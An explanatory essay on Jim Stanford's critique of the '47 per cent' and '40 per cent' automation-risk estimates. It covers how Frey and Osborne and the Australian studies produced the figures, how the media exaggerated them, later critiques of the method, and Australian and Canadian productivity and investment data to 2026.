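# Jim Stanford's critique of "X per cent of jobs at risk" automation forecasts

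## How the 47 and 40 per cent figures were made, and why they spread

In the 2010s several groups of researchers tried to estimate what share of existing jobs computers could take over. The best-known estimate came from the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, who scored 702 American occupations. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of "computerisation", their word for automation by computer-controlled equipment, whether robots or software. In 2015 the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a think tank, published an Australian figure of about 40 per cent. Journalists and politicians often repeated these numbers as forecasts of how many jobs would vanish, which neither group of researchers had calculated.

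Jim Stanford, a labour economist, is a prominent critic of that reading. He was the first director of the Centre for Future Work, which opened in May 2016 inside the Australia Institute, a progressive think tank. His critique dates mainly from 2018 to 2020. In *The Future of Work Is What We Make It* (2018), a submission to an Australian Senate inquiry, he argued that impressive machines in laboratories were not yet changing work across the economy. *The Future of Transportation Work* (2018), a report he wrote with Matt Grudnoff, contains his fullest account of the American and Australian estimates. *The Robots are NOT Coming* (2020) is his longest statement of the case. *Five Contrarian Insights on the Future of Work* and a Canadian paper, *Thinking Twice About Technology and the Future of Work*, contain shorter versions.

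### Scoring 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's online database of occupations. The 2010 version covered 903 occupations, each with a list of tasks and ratings for the skills and abilities it requires. They merged these to fit the categories the government uses to count workers and dropped the ones without data. That left 702 occupations and 138.44 million jobs, about 97 per cent of US employment.

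They then labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, assuming enough data existed for it to learn from. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought equipment could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise.

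To get from 70 occupations to 702 they needed something that all occupations had in common. Frey and Osborne believed that computers could already do almost any task, given enough data, except where one of three engineering "bottlenecks" stood in the way. They chose nine O\*NET variables to stand for these:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions
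- creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

For eight of the nine, they used O\*NET's rating of the level a job demands. On manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb rates low, quickly packing oranges into crates rates medium, and open-heart surgery rates high.

A classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones) did the rest. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, which gives each occupation a hidden score $f$ based on its nine ratings, on the assumption that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. It converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function:

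$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, while large positive scores give probabilities near 1 and large negative scores give probabilities near 0. The model assigns a probability of one half to an occupation that resembles none of the labelled ones. It can also account for interactions that a weighted sum of the nine ratings would miss, such as a rating that matters only when another is high.

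Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this for a hundred random splits. Their main measure was the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen "automatable" occupation above a randomly chosen "not automatable" one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their model scored 0.894, against 0.827 for a linear model. That's a good score, but it measures how well the model predicted the researchers' own opinions. Nobody had true outcomes to test against, and Frey and Osborne acknowledged that these would exist only once computers had taken over an occupation.

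They then ran the model on all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled, and used its results to correct their labels. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) gave the example of waiters. The experts had marked them as not automatable, but the model classed them as automatable.

The last step is addition. If occupation $i$ has $E_i$ workers and probability $p_i$, then

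$$\text{share at high risk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0.7} E_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

This makes it an occupation-based estimate. Each occupation gets one score, and either all of its workers count as high risk or none do. Here is the sum for an economy with three made-up occupations and a million workers.

| Occupation | Workers | Probability | Workers counted as high risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket checkers | 400,000 | 0.95 | 400,000 |
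| Kitchen fitters | 350,000 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Grief counsellors | 250,000 | 0.05 | 0 |

The share at high risk is 40 per cent. If the kitchen fitters' score rose from 0.68 to 0.71, that share would rise to 75 per cent, but the average probability across all workers would rise only from 63 to 64 per cent. So the headline number isn't an average probability or an expected number of lost jobs.

Frey and Osborne put 47 per cent of United States jobs in 2010 at high risk, 19 per cent at medium risk (a probability between 0.3 and 0.7) and 33 per cent at low risk. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, office support and production. Frey and Osborne were more surprised to find so many service, sales and construction jobs there. They pointed out that many sales jobs, such as cashier and telemarketer, involve talking to people but don't require much social intelligence.

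The time horizon came from the authors' judgement, not from this procedure. They described high-risk occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were measuring technical feasibility, meaning whether a machine could do the work, and had left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They also took the jobs of 2010 as given, which excluded new jobs. They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

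In 2018 Osborne and Frey went further and said that the study "wasn't even a prediction". They compared it to an assessment someone might have made in 1900, when over 40 per cent of the workforce was in agriculture. The share is now below 2 per cent, but the change took generations. Their account fits the limitations section of the 2013 paper, but it fits the results section less well. There, Frey and Osborne called the probability scale "a rough timeline" and wrote that computers were likely to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon", which gave readers some reason to take the 47 per cent for a forecast.

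### Two Australian versions

The Australian figure of 40 per cent comes from a chapter of CEDA's *Australia's future workforce?* (2015). Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a robotics professor at the University of Sydney, wrote the chapter with four researchers at NICTA, a national research organisation for information technology. They used the American labels unchanged, without assessing any Australian jobs, and remarked that further work might re-examine the labels for Australia.

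The main task for Durrant-Whyte and colleagues was to convert the American ratings to Australia's different occupational classification. They mapped the American job codes to an international system and then to the Australian one, carrying the nine ratings along. They averaged the ratings when several American occupations mapped to one occupation, and copied them when one mapped to several. They then trained a new classifier, a support vector machine, on the original US data and applied it to the converted ratings. The classifier got an AUC of 0.92 on the same test. Finally, they added up Australian employment for November 2014. Only 47,000 of 11.64 million jobs had no match.

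Four months later the Australian industry department published its own estimate. In *Mechanical boon*, Edmonds and Bradley (2015) applied Frey and Osborne's finished scores to Australian occupations instead of using the classifier. When an Australian occupation matched several American ones, they averaged the American scores, weighted by the number of Americans in each occupation. For example, the score for Australian accountants combines those for American tax preparers (99 out of 100) and American accountants and auditors (94). The second group is almost 15 times as large, so the Australian score is 94.3.

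| Share of employment (%) | Frey and Osborne, US | CEDA, Australia | Edmonds and Bradley, Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 47 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Medium risk | 19 | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| Low risk | 33 | 41.6 | 32.7 |

The two Australian studies used the same 70 American judgements and looked at nearly the same workforce, but their high-risk shares differ by more than four percentage points, or about half a million jobs. Some of the gap probably arises because one study averaged the ratings before scoring them, while the other scored them before averaging. The classifier isn't linear, so the order changes the result. The studies also left out different jobs, and Edmonds and Bradley had scores for only 93.3 per cent of employment. When they recalculated the American share with 2013 employment data, they got 43.4 per cent instead of 47, and they thought the newer data probably explained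 the drop.

The 40 and 44 per cent figures come from applying the same set of opinions about American jobs to a country with a broadly similar mix of occupations, so they don't independently confirm the 47 per cent figure. *The Future of Transportation Work* calls the similarity unsurprising for much the same reason.

### From a probability to "five million jobs gone"

The earlier numbers in the Australian press were much smaller. Greber (2014), in *Up to 500,000 jobs threatened by rise of robots, artificial intelligence*, reported industry department modelling that found automation threatened up to half a million accountants, supermarket cashiers, secretaries, typists and bank tellers. Six months later, CEDA's number was about ten times as large. The most likely explanation is that the first figure covered a handful of occupations and the second every occupation above a threshold.

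The CEDA report itself dropped some of the qualifications. Durrant-Whyte and colleagues called their results "broad estimates" and warned that the data did not account for new jobs. But they also wrote that jobs in administration and sales "will disappear", and they titled their maps "probability of job loss". They gave a horizon of 10 to 15 years, narrower than Frey and Osborne's "perhaps a decade or two", although their method had no step that could produce a date. The high-risk share, 39.6 per cent of 11.64 million jobs, is 4.6 million, but CEDA's chief executive, Stephen Martin, gave this as "almost five million" in the foreword.

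CEDA's press release, dated 15 June 2015, was titled *More than five million Aussie jobs gone in 10 to 15 years*. It changed the report's "almost" five million to "more than", and a high probability to "gone". The opening sentence was a little more careful, saying that more than five million jobs, almost 40 per cent of the total, had a "moderate to high likelihood of disappearing", but that doesn't match the report either. The report's 39.6 per cent covers only the high category, with a probability of 0.7 or more, which contains fewer than five million jobs. Adding the medium category brings the total to 58 per cent, or about 6.75 million jobs.

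The release contains another error that is harder to spot. Martin said that parts of rural and regional Australia had a high likelihood of job losses "over 60 per cent". This figure seems to come from the chapter's maps, which show the average probability across all the workers in a district. An average of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of jobs are at high risk, let alone that 60 per cent will go, and it isn't comparable with the national figure of 40 per cent. Edmonds and Bradley calculated a national average on their own scores, and it was 54.1 out of 100. Compared with that average, a district just above 60 looks slightly worse than the country as a whole, but the release made it look 50 per cent worse.

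The media mostly worked from CEDA's framing. BBC News' *Australia's robot-led future puts squeeze on humans* said almost 40 per cent of Australian jobs "could disappear" in 10 to 15 years. This wording keeps the uncertainty but omits the distinction between what machines can do and what employers will install. In the trade press, ECD Online's *CEDA report* (2015) repeated "more than five million" and "moderate to high" nearly word for word. Tuffley's *Australia must prepare for massive job losses due to automation* said up to five million jobs were "likely to be automated by 2030".

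Health care is the oddest case. Smith (2015), in *Automation to Replace Healthcare Sector Staffing*, put it among the top sectors technology was likely to replace by 2025, but Durrant-Whyte and colleagues had listed health as an example of the personal services least susceptible to automation. They did call health an area of significant impact, but they meant robots and software that would help existing staff get more done.

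Some people restored a qualification. At the Sydney launch Malcolm Turnbull, then communications minister, called the prospect of losing five million jobs alarming, but noted that the figure left out the jobs technology would create (CEDA 2015). Edmonds and Bradley stressed that they weren't predicting which jobs employers would automate. Yet they wrote that Frey and Osborne had found 47 per cent of American jobs automatable "by 2030", a date that isn't in the original.

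Even sceptics repeated the stronger version. Eureka Street's *Robots are not the real threat to work* (2018) set out to question the number, but described it as the claim that 47 per cent of Americans "will lose their jobs". Stanford was inconsistent. In the transport report, he and Grudnoff wrote that the estimate "does not mean that 47 percent of jobs will disappear". In his Senate submission, however, he wrote that some economists expected machines to be able to replace close to half of jobs "within a few years". He cited Frey and Osborne, who had not said this and whose published claim is harder to argue against.

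All this happened quickly by academic standards. In June 2015 Durrant-Whyte and colleagues already called the Oxford study "much-cited", though it was still a working paper. Frey and Osborne's journal version (2016) came out more than a year later. By then people were also using the number in political arguments. CEDA argued in its press release that Australia spent far too little on innovation, comparing A$190 million for its Industry Growth Centres with almost A$3 billion for the British equivalent. In October 2017 the Australian Senate set up a committee on how technological and other change would affect work. Stanford wrote his submission for its *Future of Work and Workers* inquiry, which ended in September 2018 with a report called *Hope is not a strategy* (2018).

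### Stanford's explanation of the appeal

Stanford thinks people were ready to believe the numbers for reasons that had little to do with Frey and Osborne's method. One reason is the YouTube videos and social media memes that celebrate what robots can do in controlled laboratory conditions. In 2018 he also complained of "breathless" media reports. A video can show that a robot is able to assemble furniture, but not what the robot costs or whether anyone has bought one.

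He puts more weight on insecurity. By his count in the Senate submission, barely 6 million Australians, less than half the labour force, had a full-time paid job with basic entitlements such as sick leave. Stanford thinks workers with irregular hours and stagnant wages are wrong to blame technology, but he calls their fear of it understandable because their livelihoods are already insecure. In the decades after the Second World War, he argues, businesses were adopting machinery faster, but Australians tended to see new technology as an opportunity because governments were committed to full employment and working hours were falling.

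Finally, Stanford points to an assumption that both sides of the debate share. Optimists expect automation to bring leisure and high wages, and pessimists expect mass unemployment, but both assume the robots are coming. They argue about the consequences of accelerating automation, though neither side has checked whether it is accelerating. In the Canadian paper, he writes that people usually take it for granted that technology is what is transforming work. A figure like 47 per cent suits both sides because each can use it as a starting point for its argument.

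This is plausible, but it's an interpretation, since Stanford infers the public mood from the state of the labour market rather than from opinion surveys. It also explains the demand for these forecasts better than the supply. CEDA's members weren't insecure workers, and a good part of the figure's spread in Australia can be explained by a press office that had a large round number to publicise and an organisation that wanted more spending on innovation.

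Stanford cares about the story's popularity because he thinks it misdirects policy. If technology is an outside force that nobody controls, the obvious response is for workers to learn new skills and for government to pay for training. Stanford wants stronger vocational education, but he argues that skills are of little use without jobs that need them, and he says that most new Australian jobs have been in fields like retail, hospitality and care. Better-educated people do get better jobs, but he suspects that this is partly because employers use degrees to ration scarce positions. He also warns that specific technical skills, such as a particular programming language, can quickly go out of date. The focus on retraining also draws attention away from the causes he considers more important: weak business investment, and changes in labour and economic policy that have reduced workers' bargaining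 power.

CEDA's press release fits this account only in part. It went straight from the five million jobs to innovation funding and reskilling. But CEDA recommended Denmark's model, which combines retraining with easier hiring and firing and generous unemployment benefits. It also pointed out that Australia's benefits for a single person who had recently lost a job were the lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

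## Why a high risk score does not mean a lost job

A high score leads to unemployment only if the score is right, an employer installs the equipment, and the displaced workers don't find other jobs. Stanford's arguments are mostly about employers and total employment, and he says little about the classifier that produces the scores. He cites Frey and Osborne in a footnote in the Senate submission, and in his Canadian paper, the Public Policy Forum's *Thinking Twice About Technology* (2020), he cites them without discussing how they got their number.

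Stanford is more specific in the transport report with Grudnoff, which he also sent to a Queensland parliamentary inquiry with his *Submission to Transport and Public Works Committee Inquiry into Transport Technology* (2018). But the report is fairly kind to Osborne and Frey's estimate, calling it "insightful" as an indicator of how many people's working lives will change and describing the method as "detailed skills audits". It also says the study found no consistent relation between a job's skill level and its risk, whereas Osborne and Frey themselves say that workers in the exposed jobs tend to have less education and, typically, lower incomes. Other economists make the detailed case against the scores.

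### Doubts about the scores

In *Behind the headline number*, University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019) begin with the 70 hand-labelled occupations. The Oxford panel marked 37 of them as automatable, including accountants and auditors. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for that job, such as interviewing workers, recommending changes to management and developing accounting systems. Coelli and Borland find it hard to see how the panel could have agreed that equipment would do all of this.

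Coelli and Borland attribute much of the problem to the question the panel was asked. The panel had to assume that plenty of data was available, but collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Of the 13 managerial, professional and technical occupations that the panel marked as automatable, 12 have average or above-average ratings for "getting information". They also suspect that machine-learning experts overrate what their own field can do. That may be true, but they have no direct evidence about this panel.

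Coelli and Borland also question the nine variables. O\*NET offered 246 job characteristics, and Frey and Osborne gave no detailed reason for choosing these nine. Writing, design or complex problem-solving could have represented creative intelligence just as well. Frey and Osborne treated manual dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet occupations with a probability near 1 rate about a point higher on it than occupations with a probability near 0. This is a less serious problem than it seems, because jobs that need skilled hands often need less negotiation or originality, which raises their probability of automation. When Coelli and Borland put all nine variables into a simple model of the panel's labels, manual dexterity did lower the predicted chance of automation, as the theory requires, but finger dexterity and negotiation still raised it.

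In their most useful calculation, they varied the 0.7 cut-off. They also fitted two models of their own to the same 70 labels.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's scores | Coelli and Borland's linear model | Coelli and Borland's non-linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

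These are shares of US employees in 2010. They exclude the self-employed, which is why the second row starts with 48.2 per cent instead of 47. At a cut-off of 0.95, the share ranges from 17 to 47 per cent depending on the model, although all three models are based on the same opinions.

Frey and Osborne's risk scores cluster near 0 and 1, with few in between. Frey and Osborne interpreted the gap to mean that automation would come in two waves with a pause between them, and Stanford and Grudnoff repeated the U-shaped distribution as a finding. Coelli and Borland think the shape is probably an artefact of using a logistic function on labels that split almost evenly between yes and no.

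### Nine per cent instead of 47

People with the same job title can do different work. One bookkeeper enters invoices all day, while another also advises clients and trains new staff. An occupation-based estimate gives both the same score. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) tried to allow for this difference with a task-based estimate. They found that 9 per cent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. This estimate is also about technical feasibility. In its summary, *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, ZEW, the research institute behind the study, describes these jobs as "technically automatable" within two decades.

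Arntz and colleagues used an OECD survey in which individual workers described what they do at work. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores related to the tasks American workers reported, then used that relation to predict a score for each worker. Their 9 per cent estimate therefore still depends on the Oxford panel's 70 opinions. Borland and Coelli (2017), in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs?*, used the same approach for Australia and also got about 9 per cent. *The time-less threat of automation* (2024), a study of Australian employment, contrasts that figure with Edmonds and Bradley's 44 per cent.

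Two years later, Coelli and Borland doubted that differences between workers in the same occupation explained the low figure. The survey data sort workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, and they think this hides most of the differences between occupations. If a group contains two equally large occupations with scores of 0.95 and 0.25, an occupation-based count puts half of its workers at high risk. But if the survey can't distinguish the two occupations, every worker in the group gets a score of about 0.6, and the high-risk share drops to zero even when workers within each occupation don't differ.

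Osborne and Frey made a similar complaint about broad groups in their 2018 reply. They conceded that their own method ignored variation within occupations, but thought this mattered little because a cashier or taxi driver does essentially the same job everywhere. Their sharpest objection was that Arntz and colleagues had included workers' sex, education and income in the model, which made a female taxi driver with a PhD safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. This criticism is fair, because although education and pay might stand in for tasks that the survey missed, it's hard to see why a driver's sex would affect whether a machine could replace her. Still, a later OECD study without demographic variables put the share at 14 per cent, so those variables probably don't explain most of the gap between 9 and 47 per cent.

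Osborne and Frey also argued that their model was better than the later OECD one at predicting labels it hadn't seen. But this test only measures agreement with the panel that assigned the labels. If the panel was wrong about accountants and similar jobs, a model that predicts its labels better will also reproduce its mistakes more closely. Machine learning may not suit the problem at all, because this classifier had only opinions to learn from, whereas a spam filter learns from messages that people have already identified as spam.

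The 9 per cent figure shouldn't reassure anyone much. As Stanford and Grudnoff point out, an employer can automate some tasks and combine the rest into fewer jobs. If equipment does half the work of ten clerks, the remaining work may fill only five jobs. A study that counts a job as automatable only if a machine could do all of it would count none of these ten. Osborne and Frey made much the same argument about tractors, noting that farm labourers' tasks in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farms in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor.

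### From a working machine to an installed one

Osborne and Frey cited Eatsa, a restaurant chain with no waiters that they said had opened in 2016, as evidence that their model was right about waiters. Eatsa showed that equipment could replace waiters in one kind of restaurant, but not that most restaurants would want to replace them.

This is where Stanford's own critique starts. In the Senate submission, Stanford lists what usually has to happen before a new technology spreads:

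- safety and quality testing
- regulatory approval
- major capital spending by the firms involved
- better infrastructure
- training
- public acceptance
- arrangements for security and insurance

Frey and Osborne deliberately left these factors out of their scores, so the list is a stronger objection to reading 47 per cent as a forecast than to the estimate itself.

Stanford's main example is driverless vehicles. The Oxford panel had labelled taxi, bus and delivery drivers as automatable. In the transport report, Stanford and Grudnoff accept that the technology was advancing faster than expected. In their account, one limit is the operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and light in which a system is designed to work safely. A truck that can drive itself on a dry motorway may still need a driver for the rest of the trip. The driver becomes unnecessary only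 when the domain covers everything that happens in normal driving.

Even a truck that met this standard would need suitable roads, a reliable communications network and control centres, which together cost more than any single company could pay. Many Australian transport firms are very small and would struggle to finance even their own vehicles. Other road users also share some of the benefits, such as fewer accidents and less congestion, so a purchase that makes sense for society can look like a poor investment to the company. Regulators also have to write rules, and insurers have to work out what to charge for unfamiliar risks.

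Then there is the existing fleet. The United States had 3.5 million heavy trucks on the road when Stanford and Grudnoff wrote, and they cite a forecast that trucking firms could be buying 60,000 autonomous-capable ones a year by 2035. At that pace, they say, it would take ten more years to reach 10 per cent of the fleet. Their arithmetic is off. Ten per cent is 350,000 trucks, which takes just under six years:

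$$\frac{0.10 \times 3{,}500{,}000}{60{,}000} \approx 5.8$$

Six years is still a long time for a tenth of the fleet, but the calculation assumes sales never rise above 60,000. It also counts trucks instead of the work they do, and a driverless truck could run more hours a day.

Employers also have to redesign jobs by breaking them into tasks, building systems to do some of those tasks, and combining the rest with new work such as monitoring the equipment. Stanford and Grudnoff expect this to take considerable management time and experimentation.

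Driverless trucks face nearly every obstacle on Stanford's list, but a program that plans routes or processes documents doesn't need new roads or the trust of other motorists. Stanford and Grudnoff themselves expected computers to spread sooner in management, data and support work, where a single business can install them with little public attention. Office support was a large part of Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, so the truck example probably overstates the delay for many of those jobs.

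Stanford's forecasts for driverless vehicles also became more confident. In the 2018 report, he and Grudnoff gave three scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Driverless road transport | Transport jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady change | 50% | Levels 3 and 4 widespread within 15 years | No dramatic fall overall, and possibly some growth |
| Faster change | 35% | Level 4 or higher in far-reaching use within a decade | Measurable technological unemployment |
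| Deferred change | 15% | Levels 3 and 4 take 25 years or longer | More gradual effects |

On the industry's scale, a level 3 vehicle needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 vehicle needs nobody in the conditions it is designed for. The authors thus put an 85 per cent probability on substantial automation within 15 years. In the Public Policy Forum paper two years later, Stanford cited the 2018 report and wrote that the shift to self-driving vehicles would "almost certainly" be slow and take "multiple decades". The two don't flatly contradict each other, since full automation could well take longer than levels 3 and 4. But a reader of the later paper wouldn't guess that he had recently put the chance of measurable job losses among transport workers at about one in three.

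In *The Future of Transportation Work*, which the transport industry's main superannuation fund commissioned, Stanford identifies the spread of insecure employment as a greater threat to good transport jobs than driverless vehicles.

### Fixed work or full employment?

If the equipment works and employers buy it, some people lose their jobs, but total employment depends on how much other work there is. In slides from April 2018, Stanford expresses the pessimists' and the optimists' views as two formulas and rejects both.

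The pessimists' formula is

$$E = \frac{Q}{q}$$

where $E$ is employment, $Q$ is output and $q$ is output per worker. An economy that makes 1,000 units, at 10 per worker, employs 100 people. If robots double output per worker and the economy still makes 1,000 units, it employs 50. The equation is true by definition. Stanford's objection is to the assumption that $Q$ stays fixed. In percentage terms, employment growth is roughly output growth minus productivity growth, so employment falls only if productivity grows faster than output. In the decades after the Second World War productivity grew quickly, but so did demand, and unemployment stayed low.

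The optimists' formula is

$$E = L_s$$

where $L_s$ is the number of workers available. Automation displaces some of them, but the market moves them into other jobs, perhaps with help from retraining and lower interest rates. Wages rise along with productivity. Stanford sees no reason why the number of new jobs should match the number lost, or why a deregulated labour market should reach full employment.

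Stanford's evidence is that Australia was already short of full employment. In his Senate submission, he counts over three million underused workers: 725,000 unemployed, 1.1 million who wanted more hours, 400,000 who had left the labour force since the 2008 financial crisis, and over a million who wanted work but weren't officially in the labour force. The last two groups probably overlap, since someone who gave up looking but still wants a job could be in both. Without the 400,000, the total is still about 2.8 million.

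The two formulas can both be true. If everyone has a job, output is simply $q \times L_s$. What the two sides really disagree about is whether people, businesses and governments will spend enough to buy all that output. Stanford thinks this can happen but doesn't happen automatically, and he lists several things that could offset the jobs lost:

- People have to design, build, operate and maintain the new machines.
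- New technology makes new products possible, such as smartphone apps, and people find work producing them.
- Lower prices or better quality can increase sales. Higher productivity can also raise demand, provided that employers pass some of the gain on in wages.
- Shorter working hours spread the same work over more people. If an economy needs 3,800 hours of work a week, it has 100 jobs at 38 hours each, or about 106 at 36 hours.
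- Governments can aim for full employment by cutting interest rates, spending more, or creating jobs directly in public services and infrastructure.

In his table of these effects, the entry for the net result is "Uncertain".

Stanford regards business investment as the main historical source of jobs to replace those lost to technology. Railways in the 1870s, assembly lines in the 1920s and personal computers in the 1990s all led companies to invest heavily, which created jobs while the technology removed others. He considers today's investment weak. This complicates his argument, because weak investment slows the arrival of labour-saving machines but also creates fewer replacement jobs.

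### Can work disappear?

Stanford (2019), in *The future of work*, makes a stronger claim: "Work is not disappearing. It can't." In the Canadian paper he says that technology cannot replace work "in a general sense". He argues that people have to make and maintain robots, and that society has large unmet needs in care and environmental protection. He adds that when labour is cheap and workers are desperate, employers find profitable uses for them, such as handing out flyers or delivering fast food.

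The argument that robots create work for the people who make them shows that some work will remain, but not that there will be as many jobs. If a machine replaces ten workers and needs one technician, nine jobs are lost. A machine that needed as much labour to build and run as it saved would rarely be worth buying. The argument also assumes that people will continue to design and repair robots, which is itself a prediction about what machines will be able to do.

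Care is a better example, because Stanford thinks people should generally provide it even where machines could help. But an unmet need for care creates a job only if someone pays for it. The flyer and fast-food examples seem inconsistent with his rejection of the optimists' formula, because they rely on a market mechanism in which a surplus of workers makes labour cheap and employers respond by hiring. Stanford's version is just grimmer, since the jobs are bad and there may still not be enough of them.

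All this makes it plausible that human labour will always be needed somewhere, which only requires $E$ to be greater than zero. It doesn't follow that everyone who wants a paid job will find one, and Stanford doesn't say so. In the same passage as "It can't", he writes that there is "no guarantee" that new jobs will offset the ones destroyed. A footnote in the Public Policy Forum paper adds that an entire generation could suffer from the disruption even if technology creates more jobs in the long run.

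The historical evidence so far supports Stanford. Borland and Coelli found that the total amount of work in Australia had not decreased after the introduction of computers, and that workers weren't changing jobs any faster. But Stanford attributes past good outcomes largely to strong investment and governments committed to full employment. In the Senate submission, he doubts that ordinary interest-rate and budget policies would be enough if automation did cause large job losses, because they had failed to restore normal conditions after 2008. He suggests that governments might have to create the jobs themselves.

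## Stanford's test: productivity, investment and robots

Stanford also uses labour productivity (real output divided by the number of workers or hours worked) to check whether machines are already replacing workers on a large scale. If they were, productivity would surge, because each remaining worker would be producing far more. A chart in his April 2018 slides compares actual productivity growth between 2000 and 2020, at less than 2 per cent a year, with a much steeper path labelled "Productivity Implied by Loss of 47% of Jobs". The same chart appears in the Centre for Future Work's *5 Possibly Surprising Insights on the Future of Work*, a set of slides for trade unionists.

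Stanford doesn't show his working, but the idea is simple. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units. If machines replace 47 of them and output stays the same, the other 53 produce about 1.89 units each:

$$\frac{1}{1-0.47} \approx 1.89$$

That is a rise of 89 per cent, or 6.6 per cent a year over ten years and 3.2 per cent a year over twenty. With CEDA's figure of 40 per cent, the rise is 67 per cent, or 3.5 per cent a year over fifteen years. Australian productivity has not grown that fast in any recent decade. The *Treasury Submission to the Select Committee on Productivity in Australia* (2026) puts growth in the best decades since 1960 at 2.4 per cent a year, measured per hour worked.

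Since Frey and Osborne weren't forecasting lost jobs, this tests only the popular version of their claim.

### What Stanford found in Australia and Canada

*The Robots are NOT Coming*, from August 2020, contains most of the evidence. Much of it concerns equipment, because Stanford argues that businesses generally have to buy machinery or software before a new technology can change anyone's job. These are the main Australian trends he reports:

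| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business investment in machinery and equipment | 7.5% of GDP, average for 1960–90 | 3.75% of GDP, average since 2017 |
| All business investment | 17.5% of GDP in 2012 | Below 11% of GDP at the end of 2019 |
| Business investment in research and software | 2% of GDP in 2008 | 1.75% of GDP in 2019 |
| Machinery and equipment per worker | Peak in 2014 | 6% below the peak |
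| Growth in output per worker | About 2% a year in the postwar decades | Below 1% a year in the 2000s, slower still in the 2010s, and about −0.4% a year from 2017 |

Stanford considers the fall in machinery per worker especially telling. If employers were replacing workers with machines, this ratio should rise, because there would be more machines and fewer workers. Machinery per worker is still high, having quintupled between 1960 and 2010, but its fall is the opposite of what the forecasts imply.

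His robot figures are less persuasive. Australia had 83 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017, against a world average of 99 in 2018 and around 800 in Singapore and Korea. Stanford estimates that Australia had about 7,000 robots in total. But industrial robots are used mainly in factories, while many of Frey and Osborne's high-risk jobs were in offices, shops and transport. As Stanford points out, Australia had also just lost its car plants, which use a lot of robots.

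The productivity slowdown looks milder when output is measured per hour worked. Stanford divides output by the number of workers, so a shift to part-time jobs lowers his figure even if output per hour stays the same. Treasury reports that output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year in the 1990s, 1.4 per cent in the 2000s and 1.1 per cent in the 2010s. That is still a slowdown, and the 2010s were the weakest decade since 1960.

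Stanford repeated the exercise for Canada in *Where are the Robots?*, published in April 2022. The Centre for Future Work's *Canadian Workers Need More Technology, Not Less* summarises its nine indicators. Canadian businesses had cut their spending on innovation sharply since the turn of the century, and technology-intensive industries accounted for only a small share of new jobs. In the press release, Stanford said that capital per worker had been falling since before the pandemic. *Canadian businesses slow in robotic technology adoption, report says* (Xu, 2022) noted that a typical Canadian worker used 11 per cent less machinery and equipment than in 2014. Robots also remained rare in Canada, where a 2024 Government of Canada publication concluded that only a small fraction of the economy had used robotics or saw potential in it.

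### The figures to 2026

Productivity growth has stayed weak. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian System of National Accounts, 2025-26 financial year* (2026) gives these annual changes in output per hour:

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in GDP per hour worked | 1.5% | −3.6% | −0.1% | −0.5% | 0.5% |

The pandemic distorted the first two figures. Lockdowns cut hours most in labour-intensive businesses, which temporarily raised average output per hour, and the effect reversed when those businesses hired again. The last quarter in the series was better. Output per hour rose 0.9 per cent in the three months to September 2026, but only 0.6 per cent over the year, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian National Accounts* (2026).

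Comparing productivity over a longer period mostly avoids the pandemic swings. Robson (2026) found in *Productivity update*, a bulletin from the government's Productivity Commission, that output per hour rose only 3.6 per cent between June 2014 and June 2026. That is about 0.3 per cent a year, far below every path in Stanford's test.

Canada did somewhat better, but still had no surge in productivity. The quarterly changes in Statistics Canada's *Business output recovers significantly, while hours worked edge down* add up to business productivity growth of about 2 per cent over the two years to September 2025, or around 1 per cent a year.

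Stanford's picture of investment has dated. In 2020 he expected slow adoption of technology to be a "long-lasting feature" of the Australian economy. But by June 2026 business investment had reached 12.6 per cent of GDP, its highest share since 2015, according to CEDA's *The state of Australian business investment in 2026* (2026). This figure is for total investment, so it should be compared with Stanford's figure of just under 11 per cent for 2019, not his 3.75 per cent for machinery.

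Capital spending then had its largest quarterly rise since 2011. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Data centre investment continues to drive new capital expenditure* (2026) attributes the rise to server racks and processing equipment, and says the surge began in the September quarter of 2025. Xinhua's *Data center investment drives Australian capital expenditure to 15-year high* (2026) reports that spending on new equipment and machinery rose 23.1 per cent in one quarter.

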